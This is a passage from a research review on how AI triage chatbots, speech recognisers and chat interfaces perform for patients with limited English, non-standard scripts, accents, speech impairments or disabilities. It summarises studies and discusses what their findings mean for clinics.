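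*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers gave the tool 16 versions of each. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether the message included someone's opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious.

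Race, sex and barriers to care made no statistically significant difference. The tool under-triaged 17.0% of cases with Black patients and 14.3% of cases with white patients. The data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients, so they are only weak evidence of equal treatment.

Including another person's opinion raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13% in borderline cases, where doctors considered either of two neighbouring urgency levels reasonable. Most of the new recommendations were still within the range the doctors accepted. But people who need a relative to type or translate for them may be especially likely to send the relative's opinion along with their symptoms.

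The study is best known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, but that is not a general rate for emergencies. The figure comes from four case descriptions covering two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check, the tool under-triaged none of 128 cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta. Still, telling someone with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor in a day or two is a serious mistake.

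The tool was also less accurate when it had less clinical information, which may matter more for unequal access. Each case had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The tool was right 78% of the time with the findings and 55% without them. Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, it sent 34% to a doctor when it had the findings and 95% when it didn't. Most people who contact a clinic have only symptoms to report. A patient with recent test results or a blood-pressure monitor at home may therefore get better advice than an equally ill patient without them.

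This study can't show what happens to someone who writes badly, because clinicians wrote all the cases and the researchers put them into one fixed template.

### Changing how the request is written

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested how writing style affects models' medical advice, using 61 cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They made nine versions of each message while trying to keep the medical content the same. Typos and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little experience with computers, uncertain phrasing represented anxious patients, and "colorful" language represented dramatic ones. They used four models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, to assess whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed something further such as a test.

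The table shows how the advice on managing at home changed, in percentage points compared with the original messages.

| Change to the message | Rise in changed advice | Rise in advice towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (could be chance) |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 |

The paper's headline figure, that edits shifted self-care advice by about 7 to 9%, refers to the middle column and does not mean that 7 to 9% more patients were told to stay at home. Typos made the advice less stable but did not clearly push it towards self-care, whereas tone did. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for women than for men, which is odd because spacing does not indicate a patient's sex.

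*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, compared five models with ten doctors who read the same kinds of edited messages. The study used 7,356 judgements from the doctors and about 226,000 responses from the models. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors did (90.5%). When the researchers made the wording more colourful, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 16 for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model.

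A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, and then the advice should change too. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over all the edits, the doctors' accuracy barely changed, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost only 1.3 points, but it had the lowest accuracy to begin with. A clinic that chose a model only by its accuracy on tidy messages could therefore end up with one that is much less accurate on untidy ones.

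The errors went in opposite directions in the two papers. In *The Medium is the Message*, the edits moved patients towards less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most of the models recommended more care than doctors thought necessary, and rewording often increased the excess. The papers used different models and standards, which may explain the difference, but a clinic can't predict from them which way its own system will err. Too little care is more dangerous for the individual. Too much is also harmful when appointments are scarce, because patients whose writing style triggers extra referrals take places from others.

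Format can also influence clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that clinicians recommended fewer resources and more self-care when they read a case as a summary or a multi-turn conversation. Clinical details can be hidden or less prominent in these formats. This could affect even agents that only take messages, which seem the safest kind of gatekeeper. A nurse who reads an agent's summary of a call may decide differently from a nurse who took the call, even if the summary contains no errors.

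*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested how language models respond to limited English fluency, which involves more than typos and tone. The researchers took requests that Chinese speakers had typed to chatbots and had a model translate them into 190,911 English versions, each written to target levels from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). They ran 5,000 of these versions through 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model score each reply from 1 to 5.

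The models didn't copy surface errors, so a misspelled request for an email still produced a correctly spelled email. But in a separate analysis of three models, requests with thinner content, weaker organisation or poorer vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses. That would be a problem for an assistant like Vanderbilt's, because the patients who most need help with their writing would send the weakest messages.

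Reply quality also fell with fluency. One step up in any of four aspects of fluency was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in quality on a five-point scale. The researchers left out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other aspects. If the effects add up, moving from the lowest to the highest level in all four would raise quality by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.2 points higher.

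Poor English probably accounts for only part of this gap. The instructions for the lowest level of content asked for ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", and it is reasonable for a vague request to get a worse reply. Human raters gave the translations 4.1 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some meaning was lost. The scoring model's ratings also agreed only moderately with human judges' ratings. Still, mechanics, which includes spelling, had one of the larger effects, and bad spelling alone doesn't make a request vaguer.

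### Messages in other languages and scripts

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), from India, is the study closest to real intake. It used 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to a maternal health charity in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. People often type Nepali and the Indian languages in Roman letters instead of the native script, as they did in about four in five of the Hindi messages. Romanised spelling has no fixed standard, so the same word can be spelled several ways.

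The models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or lacking enough information to tell. The table shows the average results of four of the best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

| Correct label and model's label | English | Native script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled emergency | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| Emergency, labelled not an emergency | 16% | 21% | 15% |
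| Emergency, labelled insufficient information | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Not an emergency, labelled correctly | 77% | 83% | 67% |
| Not an emergency, labelled insufficient information | 20% | 13% | 25% |

The models caught nearly the same share of emergencies in Roman letters as in native script, and were less likely to dismiss an emergency written in Roman letters. The main difference was that they labelled romanised messages "insufficient information" much more often. For example, a woman asked in romanised Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in her eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o described this as a general inquiry in its explanation but labelled it "insufficient information". It correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script.

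A real gatekeeper would probably respond to that label by asking the woman to explain again, so the script gap would mostly affect the completion rate. If one in five people gave up when asked to rewrite a non-urgent question, the service would lose about 5% of people with such questions who wrote in Roman letters and 2.6% of those who used native script. The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, but the study measured how often messages received the label.

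Missing about a third of emergencies in every script is a larger problem than the gap between scripts. But many of the misses may have been fairly mild cases, because the charity's deliberately broad rules treated any headache or back pain as a possible emergency.

To check whether the script itself was responsible, Khullar and colleagues translated 453 health questions into each language and wrote every translation in both scripts. Romanised versions still scored about 5 points lower on average on a 100-point measure of accuracy, and about 3 points lower for Claude. The drop varied a lot by language, reaching 24 points for Nepali with some models on the real messages. One smaller model's reasoning suggested that it often failed to interpret romanised Kannada and Telugu at all, while in Hindi it usually interpreted the message correctly but still chose the wrong label.

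The researchers estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at this one charity. They assume that each of the 41 million people its programmes have reached sends a message to an automated triage system, which is far beyond what the study observed.

The gap also seems fairly easy to reduce. The researchers had the model label every message as usual, then converted only the messages it had labelled "insufficient information" to native script and had it label those again. GPT-4o's overall score on romanised messages rose from 76 to 83, and the share of emergencies it caught rose from 64% to 69%. Converting every message was worse, because GPT-4o then caught only 52% of emergencies.

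The models labelled non-urgent messages correctly more often in native script than in English. A clinic whose receptionists speak only English could plausibly serve Hindi speakers better with such a system than without it. This may not hold for languages with much less text online. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research that found severe drops in performance for African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi. One reason is that models break text into chunks chosen mainly to suit English, which splits words in these languages into many small fragments. The same review describes models failing reasoning tasks in African American English that they solve in standard English, so even people who speak the service's main language can get worse results.

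### Whether the reply suits the reader

A chatbot's answer can be correct but too hard for the user to read. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions* (Cheng, Anampa and colleagues, 2025) tested six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the 15 Spanish questions that people in the United States most often searched for about three common cancers. Two Spanish-speaking oncologists rated the quality of the answers at 3.5 out of 5, about the same as in earlier studies of English answers. But the average answer was written at a ninth-grade level, while the American Medical Association recommends sixth grade or lower. The answers also scored 36% for how clearly they told readers what to do. Paid versions weren't clearly better on any of these measures.

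The researchers collected these answers in March 2024 from models that have since been superseded, and they didn't ask for simple language. The study therefore doesn't show how well it works when a clinic tells its chatbot to use short sentences and common words. Reading-grade formulas are also crude, because they count things like syllables and sentence length. A short question such as "Is the pain radiating?" can be rated easy to read and still confuse people.

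Ideally, a chatbot would notice that someone was struggling and adjust. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots adjust the language they reply in. They wrote artificial conversations in which a bilingual user's behaviour revealed how well the user knew a second language, for instance by asking for simpler explanations. The user then asked a question that mixed both languages. If the user had limited or working knowledge of the second language, the chatbot was supposed to reply mainly in the first.

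Two small open models mostly copied the main language of the question and ignored the rest of the conversation. When English speakers with limited Korean asked a general question mainly in Korean, one of the models replied in a suitable language only 2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, chose a suitable language in 63% of cases when it had to infer the user's proficiency and in 78% when the researchers supplied it. So a service will probably do better by asking people which language they prefer than by guessing. Further training raised the two small models to about 85% with users who weren't in the training data.

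These scores depend on a debatable standard. When Jang and colleagues asked 25 Korean-English bilinguals to pick suitable replies, only 71% of their choices met that standard, though 81% did for users with limited knowledge of the second language. The study also didn't test whether models use simpler words for people who read poorly, which matters more to native speakers with low literacy.

### How much carries over to real intake

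Edited messages are a poor substitute for messages from real users. A person with limited English may mention the symptom she has words for and leave out the one she doesn't, rather than scatter random typos through otherwise fluent sentences. People also omit details for many other reasons. On a voice line, the speech recogniser can replace what she said with a different, correctly spelled word. Tests that use edited messages probably understate these difficulties.

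These tests can also overstate the problem. Language models wrote many of the edits, including the uncertain and colourful messages, and a model asked to imitate an anxious patient may write a stereotype of one. The doctors in *Sense and Sensitivity* are a partial check, because their advice would probably have changed if the edits had often altered the medical facts. *Sense and Sensitivity* acknowledges that this isn't proof, since two messages can deserve the same yes-or-no recommendation and still differ medically.

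The tasks also differ from intake. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, while people use them for different jobs, such as judging how severe a case is. Science quizzes and fiction writing are even less like answering a clinic's phone. None of these studies tested whether a system records the right date of birth or sends a billing question to the billing office. Those jobs need less medical judgement, so tone may affect them less, though a misspelled surname could cause more trouble. The Indian messages are the most direct evidence for a system that sorts requests by urgency, because real users wrote them to a real service. The results on clinical summaries are the most relevant to a system that only takes messages.

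Most of these studies judged a model's first reply to a single message. In a real conversation, the system can ask what the person meant and the person can correct a mistake. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, argues that health chatbots need to become much better at asking for information that patients don't realise is relevant. *The Medium is the Message* also tested conversations between a model and a simulated patient. Edits still reduced accuracy there, although a simulated patient doesn't get tired or hang up as a real one might.

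Zhou and colleagues defend testing only the first reply because someone who starts with a worse answer has to spend more time and effort reaching a good one, which they count as a form of inequality. This is a fair point, especially for a chatbot that controls entry to a service, where each correction takes another turn and gives the person another chance to leave. Good follow-up questions could make answers equally accurate across groups while leading more people in some groups to give up, and a test that stops at the first reply can't measure either effect.

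Many of the largest effects came from old or small models, and the newest system tested on triage, ChatGPT Health, wasn't tested for the effects of wording. Current models may handle bad spelling and an anxious tone much better. But a service that chooses a small model to save money could still have the problems these studies found.

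## Tests of speech recognition and screen-reader access

Tests of speech recognisers and interfaces give more information about the completion rate than tests of language models, in which the message is already text. On a phone line, a speech recogniser has to produce that text first, and a caller whose surname it gets wrong may fail an identity check before saying what the problem is. Blind people can get stuck just as early if a chat window doesn't work with their screen reader.

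### What an average error rate hides

Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a caller says "Can I move my appointment to the sixteenth of May", which is ten words. One recogniser writes "Can I just move the appointment to sixteenth of May". It has inserted "just", replaced "my" with "the" and dropped the "the" before the date, so its word error rate is 30%. Another writes "Can I move my appointment to the sixth of May", which has an error rate of only 10% but puts the appointment on the wrong day.

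The word error rate also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or bunched together. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that a 9% rate on a message of eleven sentences of similar length could mean one wrong word in every eleven or one whole sentence missing.

Names, dates and medicines make up a small share of what people say, so errors in them have little effect on the overall error rate. Behling (2026) found in *MedWER* that medical terms made up 2.7% of the doctors' words in recordings of mock GP consultations. A recogniser could get all of them wrong and still have an error rate under 3% if it got everything else right. The small general-purpose models that Behling tested had error rates of 23% to 27% on the medical terms, four or five percentage points higher than on all words. On accented recordings with more drug names, the difference was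 eight to ten points.

Street names are harder still. For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (2026), Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues recorded 78 people in the United States saying that they were on each of 29 San Francisco streets. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft got the street wrong 44% of the time on average. Several of the models are small, so a good phone service would probably do better. But the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, got 27% of the streets wrong, with a word error rate of 14%. Even when the researchers gave a list of all 29 streets to the models that accept written instructions, accuracy was only 76%. So a clinic that matches callers' names against its patient list should still expect some matches to fail.

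Word error rate is still useful for choosing between recognisers. The British bank NatWest recorded 90 people reading financial questions and passed the transcripts to a language model, which had to identify details such as the period and the shop. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, report that recognisers with lower word error rates nearly always led to more correct results (a correlation of −0.93). But the remaining errors could be serious. The recognisers got one common retailer's name right only 56% of the time. They also sometimes turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", so a customer who asked about 60 days of spending could get a confident answer about 16 days.

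### Getting 15 characters right

An identity check usually requires several details to be correct. Suppose a clinic's voice agent finds a patient's record from a seven-character postcode and an eight-digit birth date. If the recogniser gets each character right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all 15 right 86% of the time (0.99^15). At 95% per character, it gets all 15 right only 46% of the time, so a four-point difference in accuracy per character becomes a 40-point difference in how often patients pass the check.

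In practice, recognition errors are concentrated among certain speakers. Suppose the 95% is an average across two groups of equal size, one at 99% and the other at 91%. Then 86% of the first group and 24% of the second get through, or 55% overall. That is higher than 46%, but the second group accounts for more than four in five of the failures.

These figures assume that the agent never checks what it has written. Suppose it recognises each character correctly 95% of the time. If it reads the characters back and the caller repeats all 15 after a mistake, it will have all of them right within two attempts 71% of the time. If the caller can correct just the wrong characters, that rises to 96%. Saying "D for Delta" helps too, because "Delta" sounds much less like "B" or "P" than "D" does. But the caller needs good hearing and a good memory to listen to 15 characters, notice the wrong one and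 explain which it was.

A second attempt also helps less if the recogniser repeats its mistake with the same voice. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks with simulated callers. Identity checks were the main bottleneck in the failures examined, because the agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes similar problems in logs of telecoms and retail conversations. Callers who gave their phone numbers in the requested format still got repeated prompts, and more of them ended up with human staff.

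Testers miss many failures when they count only finished conversations. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voice agents, one system passed the identity check in 65% of all conversations but in 86% of those it finished correctly. It finished only 67% of all its conversations. The system with the highest completion rate finished 97%, so its two figures were almost the same, at 89% and 90%.

### Accent and ethnicity

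In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial recognisers made roughly twice as many errors with Black American speakers as with white ones. Those systems are long out of date. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer recognisers that anyone can download, using about 43,000 recordings of people reading aloud. The table gives word error rates for three of them.

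| Recogniser | White Americans | Black Americans | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 11.5% | 17.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

The first two columns come from people who all read the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the gap. All nine models had their highest error rate with Black speakers. For Whisper, the gap between Black and white speakers shrank from eight points in the small version to less than one in the large version, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-ASR, a newer model built around a full language model, made three times as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. But its error rate with Black speakers was still lower than that of either version of Whisper, so a clinic should look at each group's error rate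 as well as the ratio between groups.

The larger Whisper model did worse than the small one on Indian-accented speech. About half of the larger model's errors were words that nobody had said, often a repeated phrase. None of the models built around full language models inserted nearly as many words.

Speaking English as a second language made little difference in some of these tests. Qwen3-ASR's error rate was 4.6% for people whose first language was Mandarin and 5.1% for those whose first language was English, though Black speakers made up a disproportionate share of the English group. The gap was larger for street names in the San Francisco test, where models were right 64% of the time for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for everyone else. Systems that take in speech directly, without a separate recogniser, also show a gap. According to *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds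 Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones.

Accent gaps within Britain were mostly small in the NatWest test. Ten of the 11 recogniser set-ups did about as well with Scottish speakers as with southern English ones. The exception was Qwen3-ASR when it received audio in one-second chunks, as it might on a live call. Its error rate for Scottish speakers was then 22.2%, compared with 11.4% when it received whole recordings, so a service that tests a recogniser only on saved audio could miss the problem. In most conditions, the assistant got the fewest questions right for a mixed group that included Welsh, Northern Irish and Yorkshire speakers. That group had only about 20 people, too few to assess any one accent, but patients in South Yorkshire have said that an AI receptionist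 misheard them. Phone lines make recognition harder for everyone, with an average error rate of 12.9% on simulated phone audio compared with 6.0% on clean recordings.

Some callers switch languages partway through a call. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in two languages and played the results to 11 live recognition systems. With only English selected, three of the systems lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of recordings. Selecting both languages reduced the losses to between 33% and 46%. Three other systems lost the non-English part in at most 20% of recordings, even with only English selected. A clinic that selects only English can therefore lose much of what a bilingual caller says.

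Extra training can narrow these gaps. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues retrained a recogniser on fewer than 1,000 artificial recordings of street names in varied pronunciations, and its accuracy for speakers whose primary language is not English was nearly 60% higher than the original model's. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), extra training improved one model on every accent tested and another on all but Urdu and Indian English. But gaps for the worst-served groups can persist or widen while average performance improves, according to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field.

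### Slurred, quiet and older voices

Illness can affect speech recognition much more than accent does. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 recordings of people with dysarthria, slurred speech caused by damage to the nervous system.

| Severity | Speakers | Word error rate across the eight services |
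|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 1% to 8% |
| Moderate | 2 | 18% to 32% |
| Severe | 4 | 52% to 69% |

Callers with mild slurring could probably use a good voice agent. For callers with moderate slurring, if the best service got letters and digits wrong as often as words, it would get all 15 characters of the postcode and birth date right only about 5% of the time. Average error rates also varied widely between speakers, from 49% to 78% among the four with severe dysarthria.

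Five of the eight speakers had cerebral palsy and three had ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. None had Parkinson's disease or had had a stroke. Both conditions can cause dysarthria, but not always the same kind, so the percentages may not apply to people who have it for those reasons. The speakers wore headset microphones, and recognition would probably be less accurate on a phone. A medical version of one recogniser did slightly worse than its standard version on moderately slurred speech, so a product sold for health care won't necessarily recognise ill people's speech better.

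Parkinson's disease often makes a voice quiet and breathy, which can lead a system to discard speech before trying to transcribe it. Many systems first run software that decides whether a sound is speech, and the recogniser can't transcribe sound that this software rejects. Mansoor and colleagues tested systems on whispered speech from 107 people. Four systems dropped between 7% and 31% of the words, while six others dropped less than 2%. On one speaker's normal voice, Zoom's system, one of the four, had a word error rate of 7.4%, compared with 7.3% for an OpenAI system. When the same person whispered, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%. Whispering is an easy way for a service to check whether its phone line drops weak voices, though it isn't the same as speech affected by Parkinson's.

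Recent tests include few older people, although recognisers are often said to find them harder to understand. The age groups in the recordings that Ginjala and colleagues used stop at 65. Among Americans aged 46 to 65, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had its lowest error rate for any age group, 2.8%, while Whisper large-v3 had its highest, 11.4%. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) warns that age differences in this dataset may come from a poor balance of speakers. The San Francisco test found no significant effect of age, but only four of its 78 speakers were 60 or over. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) says that recognisers tend to do worse with older adults than with middle-aged ones but gives no figures for the older group. A clinic whose callers are mostly in their seventies and eighties would have to run its own test.

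The evidence on stammering and deaf speakers is also thin. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) listed deaf accents among the voices that recognisers handle badly and noted that personalised training could help. The paper set out risks for others to test, and recognisers have changed a great deal since. For stammering, the closest evidence is *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), which ran an open-source recogniser on spontaneous speech by young British men. About 30% of the words the recogniser dropped were at hesitations and similar breaks in fluency. Losing an "um" is harmless, but people who stammer have many more such breaks, and some of the words lost may matter.

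### When the agent cuts in

Voice agents often use a set length of silence to detect that a caller has finished speaking. A short wait suits fluent speakers but cuts off people who stammer, search for a word or stop to read a number from a card. Waiting longer gives these callers time but slows every exchange.

In the tests by Ray and colleagues, xAI's agent interrupted 84 times per 100 caller turns, compared with 21 for Google's and 14 for OpenAI's. One simulated caller was saying "I have two problems" when the agent broke in with a greeting halfway through the last word. OpenAI's agent rarely interrupted, but nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" or remark to someone else in the room made it stop or reply. Google's failed to respond to nearly a third of turns. Companies have since released newer models, but buyers will still have to choose between agents that reply quickly and agents that wait longer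 for callers to finish.

When the researchers added coughs, asides and interruptions to otherwise clear calls, the share of retail tasks completed fell from 71% to 57% for OpenAI and from 45% to 33% for Google, but rose slightly for xAI. Accents lowered completion by 18 percentage points for xAI but by only one for Google. The simulated callers had synthetic accents, perfect memories and more patience than real people, so the ranking of products may be more reliable than the exact rates.

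Pauses can also cause errors in the speech recogniser itself. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, Whisper small's error rate roughly quadrupled for African-accented speakers but barely changed for Canadians. Qwen3-ASR was almost unaffected, so this failure is avoidable.

### Barriers in a chat window

Text chat also has barriers. A screen reader announces each item on a page using a label in the page's code. If the send button has no label, a blind user may hear only "button". People who can't use a mouse often move around a page with the Tab key. In a keyboard trap, the Tab key takes them into the chat window but not out again, so they can't reach, for example, a clinic's phone number further down the page. New messages appear away from the place the screen reader is reading. Unless the code makes the screen reader announce them, the user hears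 nothing and may think the chatbot has stopped.

*Designing AI for Real Users* (Puri and Dixon, 2026) lists all of these as common barriers in retail chatbots and describes a persistent fault in Microsoft's Windows Copilot that made screen readers announce only part of a reply. Puri and Dixon work for Intertek, a company that sells testing services. Their commentary cites accessibility audits that found such faults but doesn't say how many chatbots had them. It is therefore good evidence that the barriers exist, but it gives little indication of how often a patient or benefit claimant would meet one.

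Time limits can shut out people who could otherwise use the service. Suppose a chat closes after two minutes without a message. Someone who types five words a minute can write only ten words in that time, too few to describe most symptoms. A blind user may spend much of those two minutes listening to a screen reader read the question.

These faults can reduce the share of people served more sharply than recognition errors do, because a send button that doesn't respond to the keyboard stops everyone who relies on a keyboard, while an unfamiliar accent only lowers a caller's chances. Labelling the controls, making them all work from the keyboard, announcing new messages and offering a clearly marked way to reach a person are well-understood repairs. Puri and Dixon blame purchasing more than technology. Organisations often install a supplier's chat window unchanged and rarely require accessibility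 in the contract, although European accessibility law has applied to many digital services since June 2025.

### Cognitive disability and missing research

A chat window that works with a screen reader can still be too hard for some people to follow. Guo and colleagues suggested that people with dementia might need simpler vocabulary, that people with cognitive or intellectual disabilities might need slower speech, and that software might misinterpret the spelling of people with dyslexia. Some people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may do better with pictures than with words. These were hypotheses, but they fit the demands of a conversation, in which a caller has to remember the question, compose an answer and say it before the agent moves on.

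Researchers rarely test these systems with disabled people. *Who are CUIs Really For?* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed papers on the ethics of voice assistants and found 85 with human participants. Only seven specifically recruited disabled people: three studied blind or partially sighted people, two studied people with dysarthria, one studied people with limited movement and one studied disabled users in general. Another two recruited older adults. Disabled people may have taken part in the other studies without being counted. But ethics papers are probably more likely than most to look at disability, so the share across all voice assistant research could be even lower.

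Seymour and colleagues also did a quicker review of the 46 full papers from the first four years (2019 to 2022) of a conference on conversational interfaces. Only three dealt with accessibility, and those concerned children and non-native speakers. In *Listening to the Voices*, Mildner, Bartl and colleagues (2024) note that design guidelines for these interfaces also often leave out the needs of people who could gain most from hands-free speech, such as those with visual impairments.

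### Where conversation is easier than a form

For a blind person, filling in a long web form can mean moving through dozens of boxes and then searching for the one with an error. A conversational agent can ask for one thing at a time and explain what went wrong. Puri and Dixon cite InnoSearch, which lets blind and partially sighted people search several shops and place orders by phone or through an accessible website. Another service, Be My Eyes, describes images and answers follow-up questions. Puri and Dixon worry that such services could reduce the pressure on shops to fix their own websites, but customers who need to order something today still benefit.

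Speech also helps people who have difficulty using their hands, and it spares people who read poorly from having to read and spell. A caller who can't work out which box on a housing-benefit form covers a lodger can say that her nephew sleeps in the spare room and pays her £40 a week. If the agent asks sensible follow-up questions, she may give a fuller answer than she would have written. Guo and colleagues thought conversational agents could also help people with dementia or intellectual disabilities do unfamiliar tasks by supporting memory and planning.

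Cerebral palsy and ALS can make typing difficult and speech unclear, so a voice agent may be especially poor at recognizing the speech of people who have the most reason to want one. They may manage a few spoken words and a few taps on a screen, but not a whole conversation in either form. A service could help by letting people switch between speech and typing without losing the answers they have already given.

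## Experiments with people using chatbots for triage and intake

Experiments with people can show what they choose to tell a system, whether they understand the reply, and whether they would have started the conversation at all. Tests with edited messages or recorded speech are much more common, but they can only show what a system does with the words it receives. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review, found 14 studies of chatbots meant to help patients communicate with doctors. Eleven evaluated what the chatbot wrote, and evidence from participants was limited.

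### A model alone and a model in use

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared how the same language models performed alone and when members of the public used them. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on whether each scenario called for self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen these answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

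The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave most of them two scenarios each to treat as their own illness. Participants had to choose a service and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each group gave 600 responses.

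| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

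The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Across all four groups, people chose the right service 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They tended to underestimate the urgency, and using a chatbot didn't measurably change that.

The gap looks so large because the models scored 95% on identifying conditions. For triage, choosing the right service matters more, and the models averaged only 56% on that when working alone. Even with perfect communication, people would have ended up with the wrong service in more than four cases out of ten.

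Accuracy in identifying conditions fell in two steps. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the whole scenario. Participants then named one in at most 34.5% of their answers. On the log scale used for the invented clinic, about a third of the loss came before the model mentioned a relevant condition and two-thirds afterwards. This split is rough because some participants may have thought of the condition without help, and because the researchers asked the models directly for conditions when testing them alone, whereas participants could ask the chatbot anything.

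Participants had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

### What went missing in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants added symptoms later in seven of the 16, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One person playing a patient with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

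Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly sent the other to emergency care. Only the participant sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. Bean and colleagues present the case as an inconsistent response to very similar messages, but the wrong advice was due partly to the missing detail and partly to the model's failure to ask for it.

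The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Others gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One gave a participant in Britain part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some participants limited the conversation by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one withheld information to test the chatbot. Other participants recovered well from a model's mistake. In a kidney-stone scenario, the model misread the symptoms at first, but the participant steered it back to the right answer.

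These were general-purpose chatbots that mostly waited for the user to lead. A chatbot or voice agent that controls entry to a service usually asks the questions. A fixed question about sudden onset might have caught the dangerous headache, and this approach would depend less on patients knowing which details matter. But it might not fix the larger loss, which came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. A system that routes patients itself avoids that loss by taking the choice away from them, but its errors then directly affect where they are sent.

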